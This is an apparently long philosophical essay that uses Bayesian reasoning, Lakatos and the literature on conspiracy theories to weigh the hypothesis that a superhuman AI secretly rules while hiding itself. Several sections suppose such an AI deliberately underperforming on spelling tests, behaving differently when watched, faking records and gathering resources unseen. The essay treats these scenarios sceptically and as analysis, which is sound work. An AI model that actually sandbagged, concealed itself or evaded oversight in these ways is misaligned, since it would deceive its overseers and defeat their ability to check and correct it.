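The philosopher Steve Clarke examines how theories change over time, using the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes. In a research programme, people protect a core theory by adjusting the auxiliary hypotheses around it. The programme progresses when the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It degenerates when the adjustments only explain away failures afterwards. Clarke thinks conspiracy theories often degenerate in this way, but he blames their promoters, since any theory can be self-sealing if its defenders behave badly enough.

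In *Bayesian belief protection*, Poth and Dolega (2022) question whether a poor response to contrary evidence is what makes belief in conspiracy theories irrational. If you have strong reasons for a theory and weak ones for an auxiliary hypothesis, it makes sense to give up the auxiliary hypothesis. Poth and Dolega borrow the terms "glorious" and "desperate" rescue from the philosopher Michael Strevens. A rescue is glorious if a theory that looked refuted or unlikely turns out to be right, as with Neptune and Watergate. It is desperate if the theory was improbable to begin with and every attempt to save it looks ad hoc.

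You can work out what a rescue costs:

credence in the theory and its rescue = credence in the theory × credence in the rescue, if the theory is true

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you give a theory a credence of 1 in 1,000. To fit the evidence, it needs three extra assumptions, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being true if the theory and the earlier assumptions are true. The probability that the theory and all three assumptions are true is then 1 in 1,000,000. The theory could still be the better explanation, because its rival might be even less probable, but showing that an assumption is possible isn't enough to make it a good defence of the theory.

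The word "glorious" can mislead, because you can apply it only after a rescue has succeeded. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades and never found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit without it. The proposal was false but reasonable, because it came with predictions that people could check, as the Neptune proposal had.

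The Watergate rescue could also be checked. If the White House was lying about the burglary, there might be records of the lie, and a recording from June 1972 had captured Nixon approving a plan to have the CIA ask the FBI to halt its investigation.

Lee Basham, a particularist philosopher, objects that Clarke "offers no usable standard of when a research program has become truly 'degenerate'", though he attributes this to Lakatos's approach rather than to Clarke. Poth and Dolega concede that their own distinction between glorious and desperate rescues has a similar problem. They say that the difference may be a matter of degree and that many of science's glorious rescues may once have looked desperate. They also concede that their analysis doesn't clearly settle whether belief in the CIA's involvement in the American crack epidemic is a glorious or a desperate case.

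Basham is right that there is no sharp line, but there can still be clear cases, just as a ninety-year-old is old even though there is no exact age at which a person becomes old. His objection does mean that you have to look at how a particular theory is rescued from contrary evidence before you dismiss it.

### The chatbot that makes spelling mistakes on purpose

Someone might believe that a superhuman AI is secretly operating behind a chatbot. But the chatbot miscounts the r's in "strawberry", which you wouldn't expect from a superhuman mind. To explain this, they might add the auxiliary hypothesis that the AI makes such mistakes deliberately so that it will seem limited.

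So far, Yampolskiy's story of AI systems that slowly become more useful predicts nothing new. On this account, if a chatbot gets "strawberry" wrong, the AI is pretending, and if it gets the word right, the AI has decided to show a little progress. Newer chatbots do usually get it right, which fits the story, but another ten years of mistakes would fit it too.

She can improve her theory by specifying how the staging works. The ordinary explanation is that the mistakes come from the chunks in which language models process text. It predicts that a model will make fewer mistakes if you put a space between the letters, because it then gets them separately. It also predicts mistakes in obscure words that nobody jokes about. If the AI is performing for an audience, the mistakes should depend on who is watching. You might expect more of them when the user seems to be a researcher, and fewer when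 nobody is likely to notice. This prediction could turn out to be false. She is now treating her theory much as Le Verrier treated Vulcan, although she started with far less reason to believe it.

Suppose she runs the test and the mistakes depend on the chunks, with no sign that the audience matters. To rescue her theory a second time, she has to claim that the AI knows the ordinary explanation and imitates the errors of a limited model. This is much like the attempt to save the ether. Her theory now predicts the same spelling mistakes as its rival, so no spelling test can distinguish them.

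Small language models are harder for her to explain. Anyone can download one and run it on a laptop with no internet connection, and these models make spelling mistakes too. If she says the hidden AI has also tampered with them, that is a third rescue of her theory. If she says they are just limited, then ordinary limitations produce this kind of mistake without any staging, and she no longer has a reason to suspect staging in the larger model.

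Her account of the AI's motive is also odd, because the same chatbots openly write working software, which a machine that wanted to seem stupid would presumably avoid. So she needs a fourth hypothesis to explain why the AI would hide its ability to spell but not its ability to program.

The believer might complain that the test was unfair, because the AI could have read about it in advance and changed its behaviour. Napolitano considers the same problem for human conspirators, who can also read theories about themselves. She says that if the plotters could interfere with every prediction, we should suspend judgement rather than believe in the plot. There are also many predictions about past events that plotters cannot interfere with. In the chatbot's case, the AI could not have tailored the mistakes in transcripts saved before anyone proposed the test. The believer can reply that the AI has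 since altered the saved copies, including the screenshots on people's phones, but this would be the fifth rescue of the theory.

All five rescues are possible. But if each had a 1 in 10 chance, given her theory and the earlier rescues, the theory and all five rescues together would have only one hundred-thousandth of her initial credence in the theory. By then the rescues are clearly desperate, although nobody could name the exact step where they became that way.

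### How a superhuman concealer differs from a human one

She will probably say that 1 in 10 is far too low, and she has a point. A superhuman AI might easily imitate a machine's errors perfectly or alter thousands of private files, which human plotters find hard. If you assume that such an AI exists, is hiding and can reach all those files, most of the rescues become probable and so barely lower the theory's probability.

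But that assumption, like superhuman planning, is itself uncertain, so she has to lower her prior to account for it. If she starts at 1 in 1,000 and later adds three rescuing assumptions, each with a probability of 1 in 10, she ends up at 1 in 1,000,000. She gets the same result if she includes all three from the start, because her prior is then already 1 in 1,000,000 and she doesn't need to lower it again when she uses them.

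An AI with limits differs from human conspirators only in degree. Nixon had a great deal of power, but he couldn't make a Watergate burglar's bank records disappear, so reporters could still find evidence. If a theory of hidden AI rule gives the AI limits too, a believer can say what the AI would struggle to hide. The more capable the AI is supposed to be, the fewer findings would count against the theory.

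If the concealment is total, no finding would count against the theory. This makes it different in kind from a theory whose evidence is merely hard to get, and Keeley's defence no longer helps. The people who suspected Nixon needed patience to get the evidence, but patience is useless if nobody could ever find any. Napolitano points out that a theory with all-powerful conspirators can't be refuted, but it can't make genuine predictions either.

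Someone who thinks the AI hides itself imperfectly can hold that view responsibly by saying in advance what would lower their credence and then lowering it if that happens. If they instead invent a new excuse for the theory after every failed prediction, the fault is theirs. When the concealment is supposed to be total, the fault is in the claim, because even a perfectly open-minded believer could not name a finding that should change their mind. The claim could still be true, but no observation could give anyone a reason to prefer it to the ordinary view that no AI is in charge.

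## When a lack of evidence counts against a hidden ruler

Sceptics and believers disagree about what the lack of evidence for a hidden AI ruler shows, and probability theory settles part of the argument. If finding a trace of one would raise your credence that it exists, then looking and finding nothing must lower that credence, though sometimes by very little.

### Why expected evidence has to balance

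The smoke alarm calculation multiplied prior odds by a likelihood ratio. In full, for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule in odds form is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Let H be hidden AI rule, and let E be the discovery of a trace, such as a server log in which an AI gives a finance minister his instructions. If H is true, then either people find a trace or they don't, so:

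P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one of them, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. That turns the equation into:

P(H) = P(H | E)P(E) + P(H | not E)P(not E)

P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, so your prior is a weighted average of the two credences you might end up with. An average lies between the numbers that go into it. If a trace would push your credence above the prior, the lack of one has to push it below. (The only exception is when you were already certain whether a trace would turn up.)

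Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that name. The name is new, but the rule is standard statistics. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein for it.

Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in a 1631 book. In these trials, a bad life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good one, since witches were said to try to seem virtuous. Fear and calm in prison were both signs of guilt. If the judges knew that the inquiry would make them more confident whatever it found, they should have been that confident before it started, and the inquiry was pointless. Spee noticed the trick because he had seen so many trials. Yudkowsky adds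 that anyone following just one would hear only one argument from each pair, and so might miss it.

The rule also governs how much your credence should change. A small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. The server log would be strong evidence, but hardly anyone expects it to turn up tomorrow, so another day without it should lower your credence only very slightly. This may be why finding nothing feels like no evidence at all.

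### Earl Warren's ominous sign

Yudkowsky's best-known example, in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, is testimony he found in a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Earl Warren gave it at a congressional hearing in San Francisco on 21 February 1942, about eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Warren was then California's attorney general, according to the heading of the hearing transcript, *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*. Dawes calls him the governor, an office he won later that year. People feared that Japanese Americans had formed a "fifth column", a group that secretly helps an enemy from inside the country, but there had been no sabotage.

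Warren called the absence of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", according to the text in Digital History's *California Attorney General Earl Warren*. It convinced him, more than perhaps any other factor, that saboteurs had timed their attack, as Japan had timed Pearl Harbor. Masaoka's *Some Recollections of, and Reflections on, 1942* also quotes his warning in the testimony that "we are approaching an invisible deadline". The attack never came, but the government still forced roughly 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps.

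Yudkowsky compares how probable it was that there would be no sabotage with and without a fifth column. A fifth column might have held back for a while, but the absence of sabotage was more probable if there was no fifth column to commit it. The likelihood ratio was therefore below 1, and the quiet months should have lowered Warren's credence in a fifth column.

Several commenters on the essay defend Warren. One of them separates three possibilities: no plot, scattered saboteurs without a leader, and a disciplined fifth column that can wait for orders. Scattered saboteurs would probably have sabotaged something by February, so the lack of sabotage favoured a disciplined fifth column, which was more dangerous, over a disorganised one. On this reading, Warren was talking about what kind of enemy California faced, and he had other reasons to think it faced one.

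That is a fair account of how someone could say what Warren said without breaking the laws of probability. Suppose he began 95 per cent confident that there was a fifth column, and that silence was half as probable with one as without. His odds would fall from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, so he would still be about 90 per cent confident. He could stay worried, but the silence should make him less confident that there was a plot.

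The longer version of the testimony makes the generous reading harder to accept, though. Just before the famous line, Warren complained that many people took the lack of sabotage to mean that nobody had planned any. The lack of sabotage supported their doubts about a plot, but he treated it as evidence against them. He also said that "the only reason we haven't had a disaster" was that the plotters had set a different date, overlooking the obvious alternative that there were no plotters.

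The silence suggested that any fifth column was probably a patient one, and he mistakenly treated this as evidence that a fifth column existed. He reasoned as if its existence were already settled. Since he gave no date for the deadline, he never had to change his mind, however long the quiet continued.

Another commenter objects that sabotage and the lack of sabotage can both be evidence of a fifth column, because either could happen if there is one. This confuses observations that a hypothesis allows with observations that make it more probable, and the commenter's own example shows the difference. Someone flips a coin, then eats a sandwich. After heads, he eats tuna with probability 3/4 and chicken with probability 1/4. After tails, he eats turkey with probability 3/4 and chicken with probability 1/4. A chicken sandwich is compatible with heads, but if you see him eat one, you learn nothing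 about the coin, because he is just as likely to eat chicken after tails.

### A worked example with two kinds of hidden ruler

The same mistake is easy to make about hidden AI rule, and an example with invented numbers illustrates it. Suppose your prior for hidden AI rule is 1 per cent, split into 0.9 per cent for the leaky version and 0.1 per cent for the total concealment version. The other 99 per cent is your prior for no hidden ruler.

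People then carry out a thorough search and find nothing. If the leaky version were true, there would be only a 1 in 10 chance of this silence. If total concealment were true, silence would be certain, and it would also be certain if there were no ruler. (Real searches throw up false leads too. But if false leads are equally common in all three cases, they cancel out and the results below stay the same.)

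We update by multiplying each prior by the probability of silence under that hypothesis. The products add up to 99.19 per cent, so we divide each by 0.9919 to make the new credences add up to 100 per cent.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of silence | Product | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky version | 0.9% | 0.1 | 0.09% | 0.0907% |
| Total concealment version | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1008% |
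| No hidden ruler | 99% | 1 | 99% | 99.8084% |

Your credence in hidden AI rule, counting both versions, has fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.19 per cent. You can check this with the odds form of Bayes' rule. If an AI rules, the probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.19. If no AI rules, it is 1. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 0.19 gives new odds of about 1 to 521, or 0.19 per cent.

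Within your credence in hidden AI rule, the share that belongs to total concealment rises from 10 per cent before the search to about 53 per cent afterwards (0.1 divided by 0.19). A believer who spends most of her time asking what the hidden AI is like will notice this shift. She used to think that the AI probably left traces, and now she thinks it more likely than not that it leaves none. This can feel like a discovery, since her picture of the AI gets sharper with every failed search. But the picture only describes what the AI would be like if it existed, and the probability that it exists has dropped by four-fifths.

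Her mistake is more tempting because the probability of total concealment rose, from 0.1 per cent to 0.1008 per cent, so the silence is, strictly speaking, evidence for it. The rise comes entirely from the collapse of the leaky version, which lost probability to the other two hypotheses in proportion to what they already had. "No hidden ruler" had 990 times as much as total concealment, so it gained 990 times as much. The odds of total concealment against no hidden ruler were therefore 1 to 990 both before and after the search, and the silence doesn't help anyone choose between them.

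Someone who starts with the priors in the table and hears that the search found nothing may conclude that the ruler must be the kind that leaves no traces. If she keeps her full 1 per cent credence in a hidden ruler and assigns all of it to total concealment, she gives that version about ten times the credence that the evidence supports. She has moved 0.9 percentage points from a version that failed a test to one that can't be tested, when nearly all of that should have gone to there being no ruler.

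The example also shows that the expected changes in your credence balance. Before the search, the chance of finding a trace was 0.9 × 0.9 per cent, or 0.81 per cent. A trace would have raised your credence from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, since in this example only a leaky ruler leaves one. The chance of finding nothing was 99.19 per cent, and finding nothing lowers your credence by about 0.81 percentage points. If you multiply each change by its probability, you get an expected rise of about 0.80 percentage points and an equal expected fall.

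If a second search, as good as the first, covered places nobody had checked and also found nothing, your credence in hidden AI rule would fall to about 0.11 per cent. Total concealment would make up 92 per cent of that. Further searches that found nothing would barely matter, because they could not lower your credence below about 0.101 per cent, the probability of total concealment once the leaky version has been ruled out. Repeating the first search would tell you even less, because it would cover the same places again.

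### How the result depends on the inputs

Suppose instead that the search had only a 1 in 10 chance of finding a trace if the leaky version was true. The probability of finding nothing under the leaky version is then 0.9. Credence in hidden AI rule falls only from 1 per cent to 0.91 per cent, and total concealment's share of that credence rises from 10 per cent to 11 per cent. A person who has read the news for a few years and seen no sign of an AI ruler might be in roughly this position, and would be justified in lowering his credence slightly.

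How the prior is divided between the two versions matters just as much. If the thorough search is repeated with the leaky version at 0.1 per cent and total concealment at 0.9 per cent, finding nothing again lowers the probability of hidden AI rule to 0.91 per cent. A thorough search therefore changes the mind of someone who mostly suspected total concealment no more than a weak search changes the mind of someone who mostly suspected the leaky version.

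This could tempt people to put all their credence in total concealment from the start, since a lack of evidence would then not count against their view. Such a prior breaks no law of probability, but a person who adopts it gives up the possibility of confirmation. If the AI leaves no trace anyone could find, then finding a trace would refute that version of the theory. The server log would prove that a less thoroughly hidden AI was in control, so the person who had assumed total concealment couldn't cite it as proof that she was right.

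### Would a trace have turned up?

In these examples, if a search had a chance d of finding a trace under the leaky version, finding nothing multiplies the odds of that version against no ruler by a likelihood ratio of 1 − d. When d is 90 per cent, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. When it is 50 per cent they halve, and when it is 1 per cent they hardly change. Silence is therefore strong evidence against the leaky version only if the search would probably have found a trace. For a real AI, the value of d depends on facts about computers, money and institutions.

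Boudry gives an example in which d is high in *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. The theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center has a problem besides the missing residue. Demolition experts say that preparing a large building for demolition can take weeks or months, yet none of the many employees and visitors in the towers noticed anything suspicious. This lack of witnesses counts against the theory because crews working inside the walls of an occupied office are hard to miss.

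Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, has written about cases in which d is low. He uses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of fishing with a net. If the holes in the net are so big that small fish slip through, you will catch only big fish whether or not the lake has small ones. Catching a lot of fish that are all more than ten inches long is then no evidence that the lake has no small fish. Anyone who searches for a hidden AI ruler should likewise ask whether their methods would detect one if it existed. A journalist who relies on company press releases would probably miss it.

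Sober also argues that if a fossil halfway between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, failing to find one is evidence that they don't. But animals rarely fossilise, and people have dug up only a small part of the ground, so the missing fossil is usually very weak evidence. Yudkowsky makes the same point about creationists who complain of gaps in the fossil record. They add up many tiny pieces of evidence from missing fossils and ignore the strong evidence from the fossils people have found.

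Sober measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio alone, a principle philosophers call the law of likelihood. This is useful here because it doesn't require priors, which believers and sceptics are least likely to agree on. In the worked example, silence favours both no ruler and total concealment over the leaky version, each by 10 to 1. It doesn't favour either of those two over the other, and a believer and a sceptic can both accept that without agreeing on anything else.

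### "Noseeum" inferences

The philosopher Stephen Wykstra reached a similar condition in the debate over whether suffering disproves God. Some atheists argue that they can see no good reason why God would let a fawn burn to death in a forest fire, so there probably isn't one. Wykstra calls this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

He thinks whether such inferences are reasonable depends on a condition he calls CORNEA (Condition On ReasoNable Epistemic Access). In the simple form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, you may reasonably believe something based on what you observe only if you may also reasonably believe that you would probably have observed something different had it been false. The encyclopedia's example is a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it and announces that it has no germs. The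 doctor can't reasonably believe that just from looking, because a needle with germs would have looked just as clean.

A sceptic might say, "I've never seen any sign of an AI running the government, so there isn't one." By Wykstra's condition, that inference works against a clumsy ruler whose orders would sooner or later reach the press. It fails against an AI that hides perfectly because, like the doctor, the sceptic would see no sign whether or not there was something there. He may be right that there is no such AI, but he needs a different reason to think so.

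Wykstra's condition is stricter than Bayes' rule, under which evidence too weak to base a belief on can still count for a little. The feeble search would probably have found nothing even if a leaky AI ruled, so it fails Wykstra's condition and does not justify claiming that there is no leaky ruler. Under Bayes' rule, it still lowers the credence in hidden AI rule from 1 per cent to 0.91 per cent.

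Believers could borrow an argument from Wykstra's supporters, the sceptical theists, who compare our view of God's plans to an infant's view of its parents' plans, or a novice's view of a grandmaster's chess moves. A believer could say the same of a superhuman AI. If we couldn't recognise its plans even when we saw them, our failure to notice any would be very weak evidence against its existence. This is a reasonable point about our limits, but it doesn't make the AI any more likely to exist. The encyclopedia notes that atheists can accept sceptical theism too, since it only weakens an argument against God.

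In defending atheism, William Rowe argued that a loving God would at least comfort people whose suffering had a purpose they couldn't see, so the lack of comfort would be surprising if such a God existed. Sceptics about a secret AI ruler can't use the same argument, because nobody expects a secret ruler to comfort people.

### When the reassuring evidence is what the plotters would plant

So far the believer has had no evidence that is more probable if an AI rules than if none does. Boudry describes a harder kind of case, in which clever conspirators might not only hide evidence of the plot but also fabricate evidence against it to mislead investigators.

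It can be reasonable to find reassurance suspicious. If money goes missing from a shop and, before anyone mentions it, one employee says he was nowhere near the till, his denial makes him look worse, because innocent people rarely deny a theft they haven't heard of.

Suppose that in the same week all the big AI companies publish statements, in almost the same words, that no AI secretly controls anything. Say the chance of this happening in a given year is 20 per cent if a hidden AI runs their press offices and 5 per cent if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the statements should raise a 1 per cent credence in hidden AI rule to about 3.9 per cent, even though they deny it.

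The balance of expected evidence still applies, so a believer who counts the strange statements as evidence for her view must count the ordinary years, in which nobody published any, as slight evidence against it. A year without such statements has a probability of 80 per cent if an AI rules and 95 per cent if none does, so it should lower a credence of 1 per cent to about 0.84 per cent.

Most reassurances are ordinary denials, which should barely raise your credence in a hidden AI. Suppose a reporter asks an AI researcher whether a machine secretly runs the world, and the researcher says no. If there were no such machine, you would expect this answer with a probability of, say, 95 per cent. Even if a hidden AI were certain to arrange the same answer, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.95, and a credence of 1 per cent would rise to 1.05 per cent. Evidence that plotters would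 plant strongly supports a plot only if you would be unlikely to see it otherwise, and bland denials are common anyway.

A believer who says that the AI is certain to arrange the denial also takes a large risk. If a researcher gave any other answer, even "I'm honestly not sure", the believer would have to conclude that there is no hidden ruler, because a hidden ruler was supposed to prevent that answer. Few believers would do so. They would more likely treat the hesitation as an accidental admission. Denial and hesitation would then both count as signs of a plot, which would put the researcher in the same position as Spee's witches.

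Two different responses can both legitimately count in favour of a theory if a third possible response would count against it. You might think that a guilty company would either deny everything too loudly or refuse to comment, while an innocent one would usually give a dull, detailed answer. A loud denial or a refusal could then each raise your credence, as long as a dull answer would lower it enough to balance them.

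The same reasoning applies when a believer only wants to set evidence aside. Suppose outside auditors examine an AI company's records and find nothing strange. The believer replies that the AI would have faked clean records, so the audit proves nothing. For the audit to have no weight, a clean result must be equally probable with or without a hidden ruler, say 99 per cent. The probability of a damning result is then 1 per cent in both cases, so if the auditors had found a file of secret instructions to ministers, she would have had no right to count that as evidence either. She would of course have counted it, so she has to accept the clean audit as slight evidence against her claim.

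## The AI that hides perfectly

Failed searches don't change the odds that a perfectly hidden AI rules us rather than no AI, so any reason to reject the idea of a perfectly hidden ruler must come from elsewhere. Philosophers have long argued about similar claims, such as that a demon deceives us about everything or that God exists but stays hidden. In 2022, a few people on the forum LessWrong were discussing a question about AI and arrived at something like the demon claim within two comments.

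### The 2022 exchange

The exchange began under a post about the group AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2059. HLMI means, roughly, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

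One reader of Grace's post asked how people could express the probability that such an AI already existed, and suggested that it might be keeping quiet so that it could gather resources. The reader had taken this possibility seriously since about 2007 because of a video game in which the player is an AI that moves between rented computers and loses if humanity agrees that it exists. Some of the survey's forecasts also rose steeply in the very near future, and the reader thought that if an AI could plausibly arrive soon, it could plausibly have arrived recently. But we know more about last year than about next year, and nobody announced such a machine last year. The reader's better point was that an AI might exist for years before it became obvious, so there would be no clear date of arrival.

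Another commenter replied that this would take a cover-up. The developers would probably know about the AI, and other laboratories working from the same published research would reinvent it within a few years unless a superintelligence hid the evidence. But a superintelligent cover-up "could as well place us in the 1800s", because that would be no more complicated than staging a twenty-second century in which AI research keeps failing. The commenter also suggested that the AI might be simulating our civilisation to learn what humanity wants. In that case, people built it in a different history from ours, and it is "located sideways, not in the past".

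A third person answered that this was why they found the idea implausible, since the AI industry is "just much too open". Someone who had worked on the survey, but said they didn't represent AI Impacts, then replied to the original question. They said the survey had no special way to record the probability, though a respondent's forecast could include it. They would be surprised if many respondents thought it more than trivial, and wrote, "We do not believe that HLMI currently exists."

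The survey's method probably ruled the possibility out anyway. The researchers reconstructed each person's forecast as a gamma distribution, a curve that covers only positive numbers. If those numbers are years from the date of the survey, every curve gives the past a probability of zero, whatever the respondent believed. AI Impacts could have asked directly, but the answers would have been hard to interpret. The combined forecast for HLMI was 29 years away among people who gave a number of years and 46 among people who gave probabilities. In the same comments, people argued about whether a respondent who writes "0%" means that something is impossible or has rounded down. A survey could show whether researchers take a hidden AI seriously, but it would be hard to tell from their answers whether they meant one chance in a thousand or one in a billion.

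The point about openness is a good objection to the claim that a company is hiding its AI by ordinary means. It doesn't answer the comment about the 1800s, since a superintelligence that could fake a century of history could also fake an open industry.

### From a cover-up to a demon

In 1641 René Descartes imagined a demon of great power and cunning who deceives him about the sky, the earth and even his own body. This is the classic sceptical hypothesis, one on which all our evidence would be the same although most of our beliefs were false. The comment about the 1800s suggests an argument that the total concealment version is another:

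1. An AI that can conceal itself totally can fake any evidence.
2. If it can fake any evidence, its existence fits whatever we observe.
3. A hypothesis that fits whatever we observe is a sceptical hypothesis.
4. So the total concealment version is a sceptical hypothesis, like Descartes' demon.

Premise 1 is doubtful for an AI that arose recently inside our world. Descartes gave his demon its powers from the start and put it outside the world it fakes. The AI, by contrast, had to be built by somebody in a physical place, which would have left records such as electricity bills. It couldn't hide anything before it gained power, so it would later have had to remove whatever its builders had remembered or written down by then. It would also be bound by the laws of physics. Intelligence might help with all of this, but no amount of it guarantees that the AI could fake everything.

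The believer can avoid these limits by putting the AI outside our world, as the commenter did with the simulation. This makes Premise 1 much more plausible. But the companies and chatbots that made a hidden AI seem likely would then be part of the simulation, so we could learn very little from them about what is running it.

Premise 2 is true if "fits" means only that the evidence is possible. But the evidence leaves the odds unchanged only if it is equally probable with or without the AI. Suppose a budget has a 90 per cent chance of passing in parliament if no AI interferes. If an AI decides the result and you know nothing about its preferences, you can't say how likely the budget is to pass. The believer could stipulate that the AI always produces the result that would have happened without it. The probability is then 90 per cent again, but an AI that never changes a result hardly controls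 events. If it does change some results, it makes some events more or less frequent, even if nobody could recognise the pattern.

Premise 3 is false as it stands. "There is a pebble on the seabed that nobody will ever find" is consistent with anything we will ever observe, but its truth would not make any of our other beliefs false. If the total concealment version were true, you would be wrong about more, including who decides on wars and budgets, but you could still be right about your job, your family and the colour of your front door. Only something like the simulation would make most of your beliefs false.

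So the argument works for an AI outside our world but not for one in a data centre. Someone who hears that the data-centre AI would have left evidence can easily switch to claiming that the AI is outside our world, without noticing that this is a different claim.

### Answering the demon

One common answer to Descartes is that the ordinary world explains our experiences better than a demon does. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel defends a version of this. A ball looks round, feels round and rolls, and the ordinary explanation for all three is that it is round. A deceiver has to use something that isn't round and add rules to make it seem round in every test. The deceiver's world therefore needs all the structure of the ordinary one plus these extra rules.

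This answer applies fairly well to a hidden AI. The ordinary explanation for a budget passing is that enough members of parliament agreed to vote for it. In the hidden-ruler account, an AI wanted it to pass and got members to go through negotiations that look just like real ones. That account still has to explain the negotiations, and it also has to assume an AI and a means of control.

The argument from simplicity is weaker against an AI than against a demon, however. Philosophers disagree about why a simpler explanation should be more likely to be true, and sometimes the more complicated one is right. Puppet governments have existed, with ministers who signed what a foreign power told them to sign. Simplicity is a good reason to give hidden AI rule a low prior, but it can't show that the probability is zero.

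G. E. Moore gave a different answer in a 1939 lecture. He held up his hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that there are things outside our minds. Moore thought he was more certain that he had hands than a sceptic could be of the premises of any argument that he didn't. Critics reply that he assumes what the sceptic is asking him to prove.

If Moore's answer works against the demon, it works at least as well against an AI that simulates the world. It does little against an AI in a data centre, because you could have two hands even if a machine ran the treasury. You know about the treasury mostly from officials and newspapers, so you can reasonably be less certain about it than about your hands. Even a civil servant who watched the budget being written knows only that people wrote it, not whether an AI influenced them.

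### Distrust that spreads

The believer also has reason to doubt her own sources. Keeley points out in the same 1999 paper that supposing a conspiracy throws a large amount of evidence into question, and he argues that this doubt can become excessive as the plot grows. Someone who starts by distrusting one company's press office may soon have to distrust the auditors who support the company, then the journalists who believe the auditors. If the plot becomes large enough, she no longer trusts the people and institutions she relies on for most of what she knows, including what made her suspect a plot.

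This is especially awkward for someone who believes in an AI ruler, because everyone relies on other people to learn about the progress of AI. She has read about it in the news and in company announcements, and perhaps a chatbot has impressed her. If an AI controls all of these sources, it chose what she would learn about AI, so she can't use that information to work out that the ruler is an AI.

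Keeley's argument shows that the believer has undermined her reasons for thinking there is a ruler, not that there is no ruler. She could limit the damage by saying that the AI fakes only the evidence about its own existence, so she can still trust reports about AI research. But she also has to explain why rival laboratories haven't used that research to build the same thing and noticed what it can do. This problem led the commenter to suggest a superintelligent cover-up.

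Keeley also argues that even the best possible theory shouldn't fit all the available data, because some of the data are false. People misremember and instruments go wrong. If a newspaper misprints the date of a summit, a good account of the summit will conflict with the newspaper. A perfectly hidden AI could have arranged the misprint as easily as the correct date, so the theory's ability to fit both doesn't count in its favor.

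### The comparison with God

A superhuman agent who directs events and leaves no clear sign of doing so sounds like God. Keeley (2018), in *Is a belief in providence the same as a belief in conspiracy?*, says that belief in a divine plan has "the flavor of conspiracy theory", with God in the place of bankers or Freemasons. He also notes apparent differences. God is supposed to be good, while conspirators usually serve themselves, and conspiracy theorists think they have rational grounds rather than mere faith.

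People who suspect that an AI secretly controls events tend to cite evidence, as conspiracy theorists do. They point to what AI can do or to odd behaviour by chatbots. Somebody could instead believe in the AI on faith, which would require no evidence but would give nobody else a reason to share the belief.

*God as the Ultimate Conspiracy Theory* (Keeley 2007) argues that comparing God to a conspirator helps agnostics, who neither believe in God nor deny that God exists. N. Russell Hanson had argued that agnosticism collapses into atheism. We don't stay neutral about other things for which there is no good evidence, he reasoned, so an agnostic who admits there is none for God should conclude that there is no God. Keeley replies that this overlooks the possibility that God works behind the scenes. If God might be hiding, we can't treat a lack of evidence for God as we would for something that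 doesn't hide.

Keeley is right that a lack of evidence doesn't settle whether a perfectly hidden AI exists. Agnosticism is the right position if it means accepting that no observation could prove the AI's absence, but not if it means giving the AI about an even chance of existing. If someone claims that a stranger in Lisbon is thinking of the number 7,413 right now, you have no evidence against the claim and no way to check it, but your credence should still be tiny because the stranger could be thinking about so many other things. Similarly, the probability of a perfectly hidden AI can be very low before anyone searches for it.

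### What would a hidden AI want?

Believers sometimes cite events as evidence that an AI is secretly in charge. For example, silverjaanus suggests that an AI may be nudging people into building data centres. To judge such evidence, you need to know how likely the events would be if an AI were in charge, which depends on its goals.

Elliott Sober, who used the fishing net example, makes the same objection to arguments that God must have designed living things. A defender of design says that the human eye would be very improbable without a designer. Sober replies that we also need to know how probable such an eye would be with a designer, and we can't estimate that without knowing something about the designer's aims and abilities. We can't simply assume that the designer wanted to make exactly this kind of eye, because our only reason to assume so is that the eye exists.

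Sober applies this to critics of design too. Stephen Jay Gould argued that a sensible God would not have given the panda such a clumsy thumb, and Sober objects that Gould doesn't know what God would want for pandas. Likewise, a sceptic who says that no superhuman AI would let the world get into such a mess assumes that the AI's goals include preventing it.

The data centres show how much depends on the aims. If A is the aim of getting more computing power, B is the aim of avoiding attention, and these are the only two possibilities, then:

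P(boom | AI rules) = P(A | AI rules) × P(boom | A) + P(B | AI rules) × P(boom | B)

Here "boom" means a boom in data centres, and the probabilities on the right that are conditional on A or B also assume that an AI rules. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the boom has a probability of 90 per cent under A, 10 per cent under B and 80 per cent if no AI rules.

| Probability of aim A, if an AI rules | Probability of the boom, if an AI rules | Likelihood ratio |
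|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.625 |
| 90% | 82% | 1.025 |
| 100% | 90% | 1.125 |

The boom is evidence against hidden AI rule in the first row and slight evidence for it in the other two. Nobody knows which row is right. A believer who chooses the last one because she has seen the boom is making the mistake Sober describes. Even then, the boom supports her belief very little, since people who want to make money from AI would build data centres without a hidden AI's help.

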